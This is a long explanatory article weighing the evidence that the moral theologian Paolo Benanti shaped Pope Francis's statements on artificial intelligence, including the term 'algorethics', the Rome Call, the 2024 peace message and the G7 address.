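# Paolo Benanti's influence on Pope Francis's statements about artificial intelligence

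## Paolo Benanti and his work for the Vatican

Paolo Benanti, born in Rome in 1973, is a Franciscan friar, Catholic priest and moral theologian who studies the ethics of technology. In the last years of Pope Francis's papacy (2013–2025), newspapers in several countries called Benanti the Pope's adviser on artificial intelligence. Some of what Francis said about AI resembles what Benanti had been writing and teaching, but it is hard to establish whether it came from him because the Vatican does not publicly name the people who draft its texts.

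### From engineering to moral theology

Benanti studied engineering before he turned to theology. His father was a mechanical engineer and his mother taught science, according to Horowitz (2024), in *The friar who became the Vatican's go-to guy on AI*, a profile for the *New York Times*. He attended Sapienza University in Rome but left a year short of his engineering degree, according to the Associated Press' *The Vatican's top expert on AI ethics is a friar* (2024). He told Horowitz that machines held less mystery for him as he got further in engineering. In 1999 he joined the Third Order Regular, a branch of the Franciscans.

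He studied theology in Assisi and then moral theology at the Pontifical Gregorian University, the leading Jesuit university in Rome, where he took his doctorate in 2012 with a thesis on the cyborg and the human body. Sources differ slightly on when he began teaching there. The Lucy Family Institute's *RISE AI Conference*, a speaker's biography from the University of Notre Dame, lists him as teaching at the Gregorian from 2008 to 2025. *Curriculum vitae* (Benanti, 2018) gives October 2009 as his start there and October 2008 for posts at two smaller church colleges. He is now an associate professor at Luiss, another university in Rome.

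The publication list in that curriculum vitae shows what Benanti was working on before Francis had said much about AI. The early titles concern human enhancement, neurotechnology and the ethics of the "posthuman". A 2016 book is titled *La condizione tecno-umana* ("The techno-human condition"), and the subtitle of a 2018 book, *Oracoli. Tra algoretica e algocrazia*, contains "algorethics", his word for an ethics of algorithms. He also wrote two essays on technology in *Caritas in veritate*, an encyclical of Benedict XVI, and two chapters on *Laudato si'*, Francis's 2015 encyclical on the environment. Because Benanti was studying papal texts before any pope could have read his work, a phrase that appears both in his work and in a Vatican text may have come from the Vatican first.

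Outside the Church, Benanti was the only Italian on the United Nations' advisory body on AI, and in January 2024 he took over as president of the Italian government's commission on AI and information, as ANSA's *Father Benanti new president of AI Commission* (2024) reported.

### His Vatican offices

Benanti's work for the Vatican began well before anyone linked him to Francis. In November 2013, he spoke on democracy in the digital age at a meeting that the Pontifical Council for Justice and Peace held for priests serving as parliamentary chaplains. The Vatican's publishing house printed the talk.

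Two senior churchmen then mattered to his career. In 2017 Cardinal Gianfranco Ravasi, who ran the Vatican's culture department, organised an event at the Italian embassy to the Holy See where Benanti spoke on the ethics of AI. Microsoft officials heard the talk and asked to stay in touch. Benanti had met the other churchman, Archbishop Vincenzo Paglia, as a twelve-year-old scout. By 2018 Paglia headed the Pontifical Academy for Life, which deals with bioethics and related questions. Benanti told him, in Horowitz's account, "Look, something big is moving." The Academy later promoted the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a voluntary statement of principles from 2020 that Benanti helped organise.

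Three formal appointments by Francis followed:

- On 11 November 2019 Francis made him a consultor, or outside expert, of Ravasi's Pontifical Council for Culture. The Holy See Press Office's *Resignations and Appointments, 11.11.2019* (2019) has eleven names for that post, including a Dominican, Eric Salobir, who taught digital communication in Paris.
- On 12 February 2021 he became an ordinary member of the Academy for Life, one of four named that day in the Holy See Press Office's *Resignations and Appointments, 12.02.2021* (2021). He had been a corresponding member since 2018. The step up meant something, because the Academy's president picks corresponding members while the Pope himself picks ordinary ones, as RSCJ International's *Pope Francis appoints Margarita Bofarull RSCJ a Member of the Pontifical Academy* explains.
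- On 18 February 2023 he became a consultor of the Dicastery for Culture and Education, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Resignations and Appointments, 18.02.2023* (2023). A dicastery is a department of the Roman Curia, the Vatican's central administration, and this one had absorbed the old Council for Culture the year before.

Catholic News Service counted forty consultants on the 2023 list, so Benanti's inclusion does not by itself show that he was close to the Pope. On the same day, Francis made Víctor Manuel Fernández a member of the same dicastery. Fernández was then an Argentine archbishop and soon afterwards became head of the Vatican's doctrine office. He and Benanti therefore had an institutional connection two years before Fernández signed a Vatican note on AI, but belonging to a body of more than seventy people is weak evidence that they worked together.

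None of the three bulletins contains the words "artificial intelligence" or creates a post of papal adviser on the subject. The Rome-based Jesuit journal La Civiltà Cattolica and several university biographies attribute to Benanti a mandate for AI within the Academy for Life, which is the nearest thing to an official brief.

### Adviser or consultant

Press reports described Benanti's role in grander terms. The Associated Press wrote in January 2024 that he "has the ear of Pope Francis" and called him the Vatican's go-to person on AI. It also called him a consultant to the Academy for Life, although he had been a full member for almost three years. In June 2024 Besmond de Senneville and Le Priol (2024), who interviewed him for the French Catholic newspaper *La Croix*, introduced him as the theologian who had advised Francis on AI. Santolini (2024), in the Italian daily *La Stampa*, also called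 him an adviser, as did the University of Notre Dame when he lectured there. After Francis's death, *KI-Berater des Papstes*, a September 2026 report by the Austrian news agency Kathpress, used the label for Benanti's position under Leo XIV.

The Vatican's own media said less about Benanti's role. When they interviewed him on 12 December 2023, in the week the Pope's peace message on AI came out, the introduction to DISF's *L’Intelligenza Artificiale sia al servizio del bene comune* (2023) presented him as a leading expert and a member of the UN committee but did not mention his advising the Pope. When the interviewer brought up the coming message, Benanti discussed what the Church could add to the debate and did not suggest that he had helped write it.

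In *The Pope's AI guru on the human impact of tech*, an interview published on 17 February 2025, Heuer (2025) asked Benanti why the Vatican needed an AI adviser. Benanti called the idea that he advised the Pope a media misunderstanding. "I'm only a consultant," he said, and not "someone who whispers into the Pope's ear". The magazine's captions nonetheless call him "AI consultant to Pope Francis", and a box beside the interview states that some of his ideas appeared in the Pope's speech to the G7.

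*Praedicate Evangelium*, the constitution that Francis gave the Curia in 2022, provides for consultants, or consultors, who serve five-year terms and are chosen for their "expertise, proven ability and prudence". According to the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development's *The Holy Father appoints new Consultors to the Dicastery* (2026), they support an office by giving opinions on questions that need particular attention. Benanti's description to Heuer fits this role. When the Holy See has a specific question, he said, "we write documents and have some kind of dialogue".

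There is a fuller account of consultors' work at the doctrine office, where Benanti held no post. Juan Manuel Granados, a Jesuit biblical scholar newly appointed there, explained in the National Catholic Register's *What Do Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith Consultants Do?* that the office sends each consultor questions in his own field as they arise and wants a quick reply. The consultor supplies a summary or a professional opinion. He works anonymously and swears an oath to keep the pontifical secret, the Vatican's rule of confidentiality. Granados insisted that consultors' personal opinions do not influence the documents the office issues. That is hard to take quite literally, since the office would have little reason to ask questions if it ignored every answer. The Catholic Herald (2026), in an opinion piece critical of some recent appointments, describes a larger role, in which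 consultors "advise, draft, and frame questions". Granados had only just taken his oath, and the *Herald*'s writer had an interest in making consultors look powerful, so the two accounts do not settle how much of a consultor's work reaches the published documents.

Benanti's denial is good evidence that he was not a personal counsellor with regular access. But if the culture office asks the same discretion of its experts, the denial does little to show whether a drafter ever received a memorandum from him. The words "we write documents" suggest that one could have.

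Benanti has also talked about meeting Francis. His most detailed account is from 2019, when his contacts at Microsoft asked him to help arrange an audience for the company's president, Brad Smith. Benanti sat with the Vatican delegation and translated technical terms. He told Horowitz that Francis did not at first realise what Microsoft did. The Pope warmed to Smith when Smith took from his pocket one of Francis's speeches on social media, with the passages that worried him highlighted. Francis liked the conversation best when it turned from the technology to what he could do for vulnerable people. Benanti told the Associated Press that he helps "better clarify the more technical terms for the Holy Father" when they meet, and the agency added that his knowledge was useful at a second meeting with Smith in 2023. Neither article records how often Benanti and Francis met otherwise.

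Benanti told *La Croix* that Francis lacked technical knowledge but understood that AI could have an enormous effect on poverty, and so treated it as a social question like migration or the environment. In all these accounts, Benanti explains the technology to a pope who brings his own moral concern. The accounts come from Benanti himself, and a friar has reasons to give the Pope the credit. Still, they make it seem more likely that he shaped Francis's understanding of how AI works than that he was the source of Francis's worries about it.

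### How the Vatican writes and ranks its texts

A papal text commonly starts as a draft by a Vatican office, or by people whom the Pope or an office has asked for help. Officials revise it, the Secretariat of State usually reviews it, and the Pope makes any changes he wants before he signs or delivers it. The Vatican then publishes it under his name alone and keeps the drafts private. The footnotes are little help in identifying a drafter, because they mostly cite Scripture, Church councils and earlier papal texts, very often the same pope's, and seldom cite a living theologian.

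Francis (2024) opens his G7 speech, *Uno strumento affascinante e tremendo*, with a quotation about God's gift of his Spirit to human beings, taken from his own peace message of six months before. An idea in one papal text could therefore reach the next by citation, without further help from whoever first suggested it. A phrase that appears in three Vatican documents may reflect one act of influence, or none. The speech also exists in two official versions, the full text prepared for Francis and the text he delivered.

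Vatican texts differ in authority as well. The Second Vatican Council, in its constitution *Lumen gentium* of 1964, told Catholics to judge a pope's intention by the kind of document he chooses, by how often he repeats a teaching and by the way he expresses it. An encyclical, a formal letter usually addressed to the whole Church, ranks high among the things popes write, and Francis never devoted one to AI. His main statements on the subject took humbler forms:

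- *Artificial Intelligence and Peace*, the message for the World Day of Peace on 1 January 2024, which Francis signed on 8 December 2023, belongs to a yearly series of papal messages and to his ordinary teaching, at a lower rank than an encyclical.
- The address to the G7, which Francis gave to the leaders of seven large industrial democracies and their guests in southern Italy on 14 June 2024, has less formal weight again, as a speech for one occasion.
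- *Antiqua et nova* ("Ancient and new"), a note of 28 January 2025, comes from the doctrine office and the Dicastery for Culture and Education over the signatures of Cardinals Fernández and José Tolentino de Mendonça, and the approval of Francis, which Periódico Avenida (2025) mentions, gives it a share in his ordinary teaching without making him its author.

Benanti was a consultor throughout this period, but only *Antiqua et nova* came from the office he advised. Any influence he had on the message and the speech must have come by a less direct route, perhaps through the Academy for Life, his meetings with Francis, or someone in the Vatican who had read his books.

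Reading may be the most likely of these, and it is the one Benanti himself has described. He told Besmond de Senneville and Le Priol that teaching documents take time, and that he hoped the work theologians were doing in the meantime would inform the Church's later positions. He also warned them against making too much of the peace message, which was about peace and not a systematic treatise on AI.

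### How to test a claim of influence

With no drafts or named drafters to consult, a claim that Benanti influenced a passage has to meet several conditions. The first is that he made the same point earlier, in a dated source, because a remark made after the speech would show only that he agreed with the Pope. The box in Heuer's magazine does not meet this condition as it stands, since it prints four remarks by Benanti next to four by Francis but gives no dates for Benanti's.

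Shared wording must also be distinctive to suggest influence. In one of the four pairs, both men appeal to human dignity in the face of machines. Human dignity was central to Catholic social teaching long before either of them spoke about AI, so this match is almost no evidence of influence. An unusual coinage such as "algorethics" is stronger evidence.

Even a close match between Benanti's words and a Vatican text can mislead if he and the drafter both drew on a third source. He has written essays on *Caritas in veritate* and *Laudato si'*, so this is possible wherever the subject is technology and human development. In June 2024, Santolini asked him what he would advise if Francis wrote an encyclical on AI. He replied with a line from *Evangelii gaudium*, Francis's own 2013 exhortation, to the effect that reality is superior to ideas. If that line had then appeared in a document on AI,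 a reporter could easily have attributed it to Benanti instead of Francis. The same problem arises with the other experts on the Vatican's lists and with the wider literature on the ethics of technology.

When the wording of a statement cannot settle whether Benanti influenced it, testimony from someone in a position to know can, such as Benanti himself, Francis or an official of the office that issued it. A newspaper's description of Benanti as the Pope's adviser does not count unless it is based on what one of them said. Testimony can also be evidence against Benanti's influence. For example, there is a claim that someone else wrote the G7 speech.

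## Algorethics and the 2024 peace message

"Algorethics" is the clearest trace of Benanti in papal texts, because the word is unusual and he used it in public before any pope did. He told Besmond de Senneville and Le Priol that he was the first to use it, in 2018. Rome Call's *Algorethics at the UN* (2023) gives the same year and refers to his book *Oracoli*, where he set algorethics against "algocracy", or rule by algorithms. That account is not independent, because it comes from the campaign for the Rome Call, and Benanti is the scientific director of the Rome Call's foundation. But a claim of influence requires only that he used the word before Francis did, and he gave a TEDx talk about it in Rome in May 2018, eighteen months before Francis took it up.

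### From moral values to numbers

The published summary of that talk, *Algor-Ethics* (Benanti, 2018), already contains his main demand, that people create a universal language centred on human beings to make moral value "something understandable for a machine". Benanti (2019) repeated this almost word for word in an August article for the Italian site Settimana News.

"Understandable" is vague, and Benanti was more exact in an undated interview with the Italian Catholic news agency SIR, given soon after Italy's economic development ministry set up an AI expert group that included him. He said the values behind a machine's decisions are numerical, so ethical values have to take a form that the machine can process. According to SIR's *Algor-ethics to ensure that machines remain at the service of man*, he wanted "tables of values, principles and norms translated into the language of machines".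 He also proposed building a kind of uncertainty into the machine, so that it would ask a person to validate its decision when in doubt. FBK Magazine, from a research foundation in Trento, quotes a definition of algorethics as the idea of developing algorithmic tools to manage the ethically sensitive side of a machine with AI.

For example, suppose a bank's system learns from past loans to estimate each mortgage applicant's chance of default, and refuses anyone above 10 per cent. The cut-off already expresses one value as a number, the bank's wish to avoid losses, but the calculation does not include fairness. If the bank used to charge borrowers in poor districts more, and more of them defaulted as a result, the system may rate a solvent applicant as a higher risk because of her address.

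To correct this in Benanti's way, people first have to decide what they consider unfair. They might say that two applicants with the same income, debts and savings should get the same answer wherever they live. Programmers then turn that judgment into something measurable, such as a maximum gap between the refusal rates of comparable applicants from different districts. Finally, they build in doubt by having the system give no answer between 8 and 12 per cent and pass the file to a loan officer.

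The machine only checks a measure of fairness that people chose, and they could have chosen a different one. Equal refusal rates and equal rates of wrongful refusal are both plausible measures, but a system usually cannot satisfy both when borrowers in one district default more often.

Benanti told *La Croix* that his definition of "algorethics" holds for everyone, but he has used the word in several senses. In *Algorethics*, an address to the G20's forum of religious leaders in Bali, Benanti (2022) listed the six principles of the Rome Call and said, "We call this approach 'algorethics.'" He described it to *La Croix* as an ethics of technology applied to algorithms, which examines how they shift power within a society. His example was Italy's Covid vaccination campaign, in which an algorithm handled the appointments. He compared it to the bridges of Robert Moses, the New York planner who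 is said to have built them too low for buses and so kept poorer people away from the beaches. Asking who gains power from an algorithm is social criticism, which is different from the engineering task of translating values for machines. The use of "algorethics" in a papal text therefore does not by itself show how much of Benanti's thinking the text reflects.

### The Rome Call and its critics

The word reached an official Church document through the Rome Call, which its first signatories signed on 28 February 2020. Benanti, who had helped organise it, later named them as Paglia for the Academy for Life, Microsoft, IBM, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and the Italian government's minister for innovation. The Pontifical Academy for Life's *Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2020) has parts on ethics, education and rights, and ends with six principles:

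- Transparency: AI systems must in principle be explainable.
- Inclusion: they must take everyone's needs into account.
- Responsibility: those who design and deploy them must act responsibly and openly.
- Impartiality: they must not create or act on bias.
- Reliability: they must work reliably.
- Security and privacy: they must be secure and respect their users' privacy.

The Call defines "algor-ethics" as the ethical use of AI according to its principles. Its signatories also promise an "algor-ethical" vision from the start of each algorithm's development, which they call "ethics by design". The Call already omits the machine language and the programmed doubt, the most distinctive parts of Benanti's concept.

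Most of the Call's principles were already widely shared. In his August 2019 article Benanti summarised a survey of 84 sets of AI guidelines, including an Italian government white paper to which he had contributed. Transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy each appeared in more than half of the guidelines. Most of the Call's list could have come from that survey.

On the day of the signing, Kahn (2020) predicted in *In A.I., what would Jesus do?* that the Call would be criticized, as earlier charters had been, as vague, impractical and unenforceable. The signatories did not specify to whom an algorithm must be explainable, and researchers disagree about how to measure reliability. Kahn also noted that Microsoft and IBM both saw AI services as an important source of revenue, and that neither had said whether it would police what customers ran on its cloud. Microsoft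 had recently won a large Pentagon computing contract. If a company gives up nothing and takes on no obligations by signing, it still benefits from the Vatican's good name, a practice that critics call ethics-washing.

Benanti knew a version of this objection before the Call existed. The same 2019 article describes a study that found the debate on ethical AI too timid, because it excluded the option of refusing a system altogether and treated the problems as technical matters not subject to democratic decision. He called the study very illuminating.

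When *La Croix* put the charge of ethics-washing to him in 2024, he conceded part of it. He said that ethics will not solve every problem but can do some good. Companies that adopt the principles early know that complying later will cost them less, and many employees want their work to have a good effect on society. He added that companies must not be allowed to take over the ethical question, because that would mean deciding against having such an ethics. These are reasonable explanations of why a company might behave well, but they do not answer the complaint about enforcement. Early compliance saves money only if a law eventually requires it, so his reply depends on governments enforcing what the Call cannot. The signatories had partly acknowledged this in the Call, where they describe legal regulation as indispensable "in some cases" and ask for new rules on technologies such as facial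 recognition.

### Francis's first uses of the word

Francis first used "algor-ethics" on 14 November 2019, three days after he made Benanti a consultor of the Council for Culture. He was addressing a congress on protecting children online, which had no obvious connection to Benanti. Gomes, in *Pope calls for urgent action to protect children in digital world*, reported that the congress had some eighty participants and that its hosts were the Pontifical Academy of Social Sciences, the Child Dignity Alliance and the government of the United Arab Emirates. Most of the address concerns abuse images, pornography and the duties of technology companies. Near the end, Francis (2019), in *Udienza ai partecipanti al Convegno "Promoting Digital Child Dignity"*, turned to algorithms that find and remove illegal images. He asked computer engineers to commit themselves to developing algorithms ethically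 and so to promote a new field of ethics, "algor-etica".

Francis gave no source for the word "algorethics". Someone who helped prepare the address had probably read or heard Benanti, or had picked the word up from someone who had. The passage otherwise owes little to Benanti, since it appeals to the conscience of engineers and does not propose putting values into machines.

The second use is much closer to Benanti's circle. On 28 February 2020, the day of the Rome Call, Paglia read an address that Francis had prepared for the Academy for Life, where Benanti was then a corresponding member. In *Meeting with the Participants in the Plenary Assembly*, Francis (2020) introduced algor-ethics as a new discipline that people were "beginning to glimpse". He said it would ensure a competent and shared review of how human beings and machines are brought together. He cited his own November address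 for the term and did not name Benanti.

Francis then listed principles from the Church's social teaching: the dignity of the person, justice, solidarity and subsidiarity, the rule that larger bodies should not take over what smaller ones can do. Algor-ethics could be a "bridge" by which such principles pass into digital technologies. In the official English, the principles "enter concretely" into the technologies. The Italian is stronger, since in *Incontro con i partecipanti alla plenaria della Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, Francis (2020) hoped that they "si inscrivano concretamente" (be concretely inscribed) in them. No other papal wording before the peace message is as close to Benanti's idea of writing values into the machine. The date, the setting and the coinage also suggest his influence, so Benanti's thinking likely shaped this passage, whether or not he drafted any of it.

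However, the Academy had taken up the subject partly at Francis's urging. According to La Civiltà Cattolica's *Una ricerca etica condivisa nell'era digitale*, he had urged it in *Humana communitas*, his letter for its twenty-fifth anniversary, to study the new technologies more systematically. Benanti was supplying ideas to an institution that the Pope had already encouraged to work on the subject.

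### What Francis wrote in the peace message

Francis signed the message on 8 December 2023, and its eight numbered sections cover much more than algorethics. In *Artificial Intelligence and Peace*, Francis (2023) started from the claim that research and technology are never "neutral", because people choose what to build according to their values. An AI system's effects depend on its design, its owners' aims and where they use it. Benanti agrees, and told *La Croix* that he was the first to say that no technology is neutral. But Francis's footnote cites *Laudato si'*, the encyclical on which Benanti had written commentary, so here the Vatican text came first.

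In the fourth section, on limits, Francis wrote that algorithms offer "only statistical approximations" of the future and that some part of reality will always escape measurement. He supported this with the line from *Evangelii gaudium* about realities being greater than ideas, which Benanti recommended to Santolini six months later. Francis warned that people who try to overcome every limit through technology, in an "obsessive desire to control everything", risk losing control of themselves. He was criticizing the technocratic paradigm and the belief that human beings can be self-sufficient, as he had in *Laudato si'*.

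The word "algor-ethics" occurs once in the 2024 peace message, in the sixth section, after several paragraphs on weapons. Francis wanted people from different disciplines to work together on "an ethical development of algorithms – an algor-ethics", so that values would guide the direction of new technologies. The footnote refers to the 2020 address to the Academy for Life, which had referred to the 2019 address. A drafter could have copied the word from the Vatican's own files without knowing its origin. The word was also in wider use by then. Giorgia Meloni, Italy's prime minister, had called for algorethics before the UN General Assembly on 20 September 2023.

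Other parts of the 2020 address reappear with small changes. Both texts say that algorithms extract data from the traces people leave online, making it possible to control "mental and relational habits" for commercial or political ends, often without people's knowledge. Both also warn that knowledge and wealth are accumulating in a few hands, with grave risks for democratic societies. Whoever drafted the message evidently worked from the earlier address, and this copying accounts for much of what sounds like Benanti in it.

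Right after the sentence on algor-ethics, Francis wrote that ethical considerations should enter at the very beginning of research and continue through design, production and marketing, and called this "ethics by design". The phrase does not appear in the 2020 address, but the Rome Call uses it beside "algor-ethical". The general idea was widely available, and in 2019 Francis had praised an Australian government programme called Safety by Design. Still, the pairing of the two terms suggests that the drafter knew the Call itself, or someone who worked on it.

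Benanti's speech in Bali, thirteen months before the message, is another possible link. He opened it by saying he would talk about "artificial intelligence and peace", and asked whether people really wanted to entrust AI with decisions on job offers, loans and criminal proceedings. In the fifth section of the message, Francis worried about systems that might judge mortgage applicants, job candidates, convicts who might reoffend and people seeking asylum or social assistance. The resemblance is weak evidence of influence, because a message for the World Day of Peace has to be about peace, and loans, jobs and criminal justice were standard examples in the literature on algorithmic bias.

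In the eighth section, Francis urged nations to adopt "a binding international treaty" to regulate the development and use of AI. He wanted it to encourage good practice as well as prevent harm, and asked that the poor and powerless be heard in the debate. This goes well beyond the Rome Call. Benanti had told the forum in Bali that the development of AI must be reflected in principles and regulations, but he asked his audience to endorse a voluntary text and did not mention a treaty. Francis's notes to this section cite *Fratelli tutti*, his 2020 encyclical on human fraternity, and *Laudato si'*. The treaty, the boldest proposal in the message, therefore seems to owe more to Francis's earlier writing on international institutions than to Benanti.

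### Where the six values came from

The second section of the message contains a list that resembles the six headings of the Rome Call. Francis wrote that AI will benefit humanity only if people act responsibly and respect "inclusion, transparency, security, equity, privacy and reliability". The list covers five of the Call's headings, with "equity" in place of impartiality and with security and privacy, which the Call combines, listed separately. The sixth heading, responsibility, appears earlier in Francis's sentence.

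Francis's footnote, however, cites a speech of 27 March 2023 in which he welcomed a "consensus" on these values, according to the Holy See Press Office (2023). He was addressing the Minerva Dialogues, an annual meeting in Rome of scientists, engineers, business executives, lawyers and philosophers with Church officials and theologians. The speech, *Discorso del Santo Padre Francesco ai partecipanti all'incontro dei "Minerva Dialogues"* (Francis, 2023), was given at an event promoted by the Dicastery for Culture and Education, which is separate from the Academy for Life. Benanti had become a consultor to the dicastery five weeks earlier, so he had a connection to both bodies.

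The survey of 84 guidelines shows that "consensus" was a fair description, but it less easily explains two items on the list, inclusion and reliability. Neither was among the five principles that Benanti reported from that survey or the eight themes he reported from a Harvard study of 32 documents, though fairness overlaps with inclusion and safety with reliability. Inclusion and reliability are both headings in the Rome Call, so the Call was more likely than not one source of the list. But a list of such general terms is weak evidence, and Benanti was only one of the people behind the Call.

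### Moral judgment and programming

The message seems to contradict Benanti directly on one point. In the section that contains the term "algor-ethics", Francis wrote that the human capacity for moral judgment is more than a collection of algorithms and "cannot be reduced to programming a machine". Benanti, however, wants to translate moral values into the language of machines. *FBK Magazine* quotes him as saying that ethical choice must, to some extent, become a competence of the autonomous machine.

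The contradiction is mostly resolved by what each man thinks a machine can do. In the same sentence to *FBK Magazine*, Benanti called ethical choice purely human. He told SIR that machines will never be conscious, and under his proposal for programmed doubt, a machine returns hard cases to a person because it cannot settle them. In the mortgage example, people judge what is unfair and the system applies a limit that they set. Benanti's proposal to encode some results of human judgment is compatible with Francis's denial that a machine could have the capacity to judge. Benanti also does not think good design is sufficient. When Jewish and Muslim leaders joined the Rome Call in January 2023, he warned that careful design does not make a weapon less dangerous.

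Francis and Benanti still differ, though, in how much they expect from numbers. Francis insisted that algorithms must not set aside "compassion, mercy and forgiveness" or deny people the chance to leave their past behind. The mortgage applicant, for example, might have gone bankrupt ten years ago and since rebuilt her life. If the system put her risk at 11 per cent, her file would go to a loan officer, who could take the change into account, but at 30 per cent the system would register no uncertainty and refuse her without human review. Benanti's safeguard brings in a person only when the system registers uncertainty, so it misses confident errors. For weapons, Francis demanded human oversight that is "adequate, meaningful and consistent", which a machine that controls when a human is consulted would not provide.

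The two positions are therefore compatible, but Francis is more sceptical in the message than Benanti was in his early proposals. Francis uses "algor-ethics" there to mean a dialogue between disciplines about where technology should go. That is closer to the Rome Call, and to what Benanti told *La Croix* in 2024, than to the language for machines that Benanti described in 2018.

### The presentation of the message

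The Vatican presented the message on 14 December 2023 without Benanti. The Holy See Press Office's *Notice of Press Conference* (2023) lists four speakers. One was Cardinal Michael Czerny, head of the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development, an office that Benanti did not advise. The others were Riccardo Lufrani, a Dominican who taught the theology of "techno-sciences" at LUMSA University in Rome; Barbara Caputo, a professor at the Turin Polytechnic who had co-founded an AI company; and Mathieu Guillermin of the Catholic University of Lyon, who coordinated an international project on humanism, neuroscience and AI. According to Campisi's *Cardinal Czerny*, the cardinal told reporters that states needed effective regulation along with "multilateral agreements and binding treaties". His dicastery also published study materials on the message.

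The choice of speakers shows that the Vatican had other experts to call on, including a theologian with nearly the same specialty as Benanti. If Benanti had been the main author, he would have been an obvious person to explain the text to the press. But he could have drafted it without presenting it, since he may have been busy elsewhere or the Vatican may have wanted to keep his part in it quiet.

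The absence of Benanti's name from the message's footnotes matters less, since all sixteen cite either the Second Vatican Council or Francis himself. Benanti reminded *La Croix* that the message was not a treatise on AI. In saying so he did not deny working on it, but he sounded more like a reader cautioning other readers than an author describing his own work.

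## The Pope's address to the G7 in June 2024

Six months after the peace message, Francis spoke about AI to the G7 leaders at Borgo Egnazia, a resort in Puglia. His address draws more on Benanti than the message did. It contains the title of one of Benanti's books, and one passage in the full text follows one of his talks almost point by point.

### How a pope came to speak at the G7

Francis was the first pope to attend a G7 summit, as Barone and Gagliardi noted in *The Pope at the G7* (2024). Italy held the group's presidency that year. According to Rome Call (2023), its prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, raised AI at the UN in September 2023 when describing the core priorities of the coming presidency, and asked for "practical application" of algorethics. In April 2024 she announced that Francis had accepted her invitation to the summit.

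Gregory Allen, an AI specialist at a Washington think tank, said in Shivaram's *Why G7 leaders are turning to a special guest* (2024) that Italy had been trying to promote the Rome Call's message and find new signatories. Italy, the summit's host, was therefore using Benanti's word and promoting a text he had helped organise. He had also chaired the Italian government's commission on AI and information since January, and may well have helped prepare the occasion. But Meloni took up the word before he held that post, and any government has its own reasons to want a pope at its summit.

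Giorgia Meloni opened the session, which also covered energy, Africa and the Mediterranean and included leaders from outside the G7 (*Intervento di apertura del Presidente del Consiglio Giorgia Meloni*, 2024). Francis told the leaders that he had a long and a short version of his address and would read only the short one. The transcript (Holy See Press Office, 2024) lacks the long version's section on how AI works and several of its philosophical passages, so Francis did not say some of the wording closest to Benanti's aloud.

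### The techno-human condition

Francis (2024) wrote in *Participation of the Holy Father Francis in the G7 at Borgo Egnazia* that the human ability to make tools "speaks of a techno-human condition". He meant that people have always dealt with their surroundings through the tools they made. Benanti had used the phrase as the title of his 2016 book, and he explained it at length in January 2023, when Jewish and Muslim leaders joined the Rome Call.

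Benanti and Francis explain the condition in the same order. Each defines it as a relationship with the environment through tools, and adds that nobody can separate the history of civilization from the history of those tools. Each then raises the theory that humans make tools because they are biologically deficient. Benanti said that if we look closely, we need to turn this view upside down, and Francis wrote that a careful look shows the opposite.

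Arnold Gehlen, a twentieth-century German philosopher, argued that humans lack the specialised organs with which other animals survive and have to compensate with technology. Benanti replied that humans have a "surplus" instead. A student takes notes, for example, because she wants to keep more of a lecture than her memory can hold. Francis called the same condition "outwardness" and said that the openness that leads people to make tools also leads them to one another and to God. In the official English text, he concluded that technology is a sign of "our orientation towards the future". In the Italian, he called it a trace of our "ulteriorità", or "beyondness", which is much closer to Benanti's description of technology as a sign of human surplus.

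The footnotes support the comparison. Francis cited Gehlen in an Italian translation published in Milan in 1983, the same edition that Benanti had cited for his talk, though at a different page. Of the full text's eighteen notes, sixteen refer to Church documents, one cites Gehlen, and one credits the media theorists Marshall McLuhan and John Culkin with the idea that people make tools and their tools then shape them. A drafter working only from the Vatican's files would probably not have cited Gehlen.

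Benanti did not invent the phrase "techno-human condition", which two American scholars, Braden Allenby and Daniel Sarewitz, used as the title of a 2011 book. But the sequence of definition, history, Gehlen and reversal is much more specific than the phrase, and it is the best textual evidence of Benanti's influence on the speech. He could have drafted the passage, or someone else could have adapted it from his published talk.

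In his spoken address, Francis told the leaders that humans live in a techno-human condition and are open to what lies beyond them, but he left out the argument against Gehlen.

### Technology as an arrangement of power

Francis told the summit that no innovation is neutral, and departed from his text to repeat the point. He had held this view since *Laudato si'*, but he now gave a more unusual explanation for it. Technology, he said, always represents "a form of order in social relations and an arrangement of power", which enables some people to act and prevents others from doing so.

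Benanti (2024) had made a similar point five months earlier in *La Stampa*, where he wrote that the ethics of technology concerns the form of power an innovation brings into society. As an example, he said that Robert Moses planned Manhattan so that the best part of the city would go to the rich white middle class. In the interview with Besmond de Senneville and Le Priol, published the day before the speech, he said that every technological object shifts power. The car, for instance, produced a public space designed for cars, and people who never drive still have to live in it.

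The source for both men is probably Langdon Winner, an American political theorist who made Moses's low bridges famous in a 1980 essay, *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* Winner called technologies ways of building order in the world and defined politics as "arrangements of power and authority". Francis's wording is closer to Winner's than to Benanti's in either of these articles. Winner's ideas could easily have reached the speech through Benanti, who was still using Winner's example that week. But the essay is standard reading in the philosophy of technology, and the Vatican knew other specialists in that field, so the similarity is weaker evidence of Benanti's influence than the passage on Gehlen.

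### Choosing and deciding

Francis then distinguished choosing from deciding. He said that a machine makes a technical choice among several possibilities, using fixed criteria or statistics. Human beings "not only choose, but in their hearts are capable of deciding". In the full text he added that a decision requires practical evaluation, and connected it with *phronesis*, the Greek philosophers' term for practical wisdom.

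If a hospital's system ranks transplant patients by expected survival, the ranking is a choice in Francis's terms. A doctor makes a decision by considering the ranking, giving the organ to the second patient for a reason missing from the data, and answering for the consequences. Francis concluded that decisions must always remain with people, who would otherwise depend on the choices of machines.

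Benanti had often expressed related worries:

- In February 2020 a speaker in Vatican News' *Intelligenza artificiale* (2020), probably Benanti, said that human beings who make choices know their actions as good or evil.
- In a chapter for *Intelligenza artificiale* (2023), edited by Caporale and Palazzani, he feared that a society run by digital feedback would cost people their "positive" freedom. By this he meant the ability to direct their own will and take decisions without someone else determining them, a definition he took from the Italian philosopher Norberto Bobbio.
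- In the *La Stampa* article he asked how AI would affect our ability to make decisions.
- In March 2024, according to ANSA's *Benanti, l'Ia terzo incomodo tra Sinner e Kasparov* (2024), he told an audience at LUMSA University that AI could weaken our powers of reflection and discernment. As evidence he pointed to how readily we follow shopping recommendations based on our online profiles.

These remarks concern how machines affect human decisions. None of them contrasts machines that choose with people who decide, and in the 2020 remark human beings make choices. The American computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum had drawn nearly the same distinction in 1976, but with the words reversed, so that computers can decide but only people can choose.

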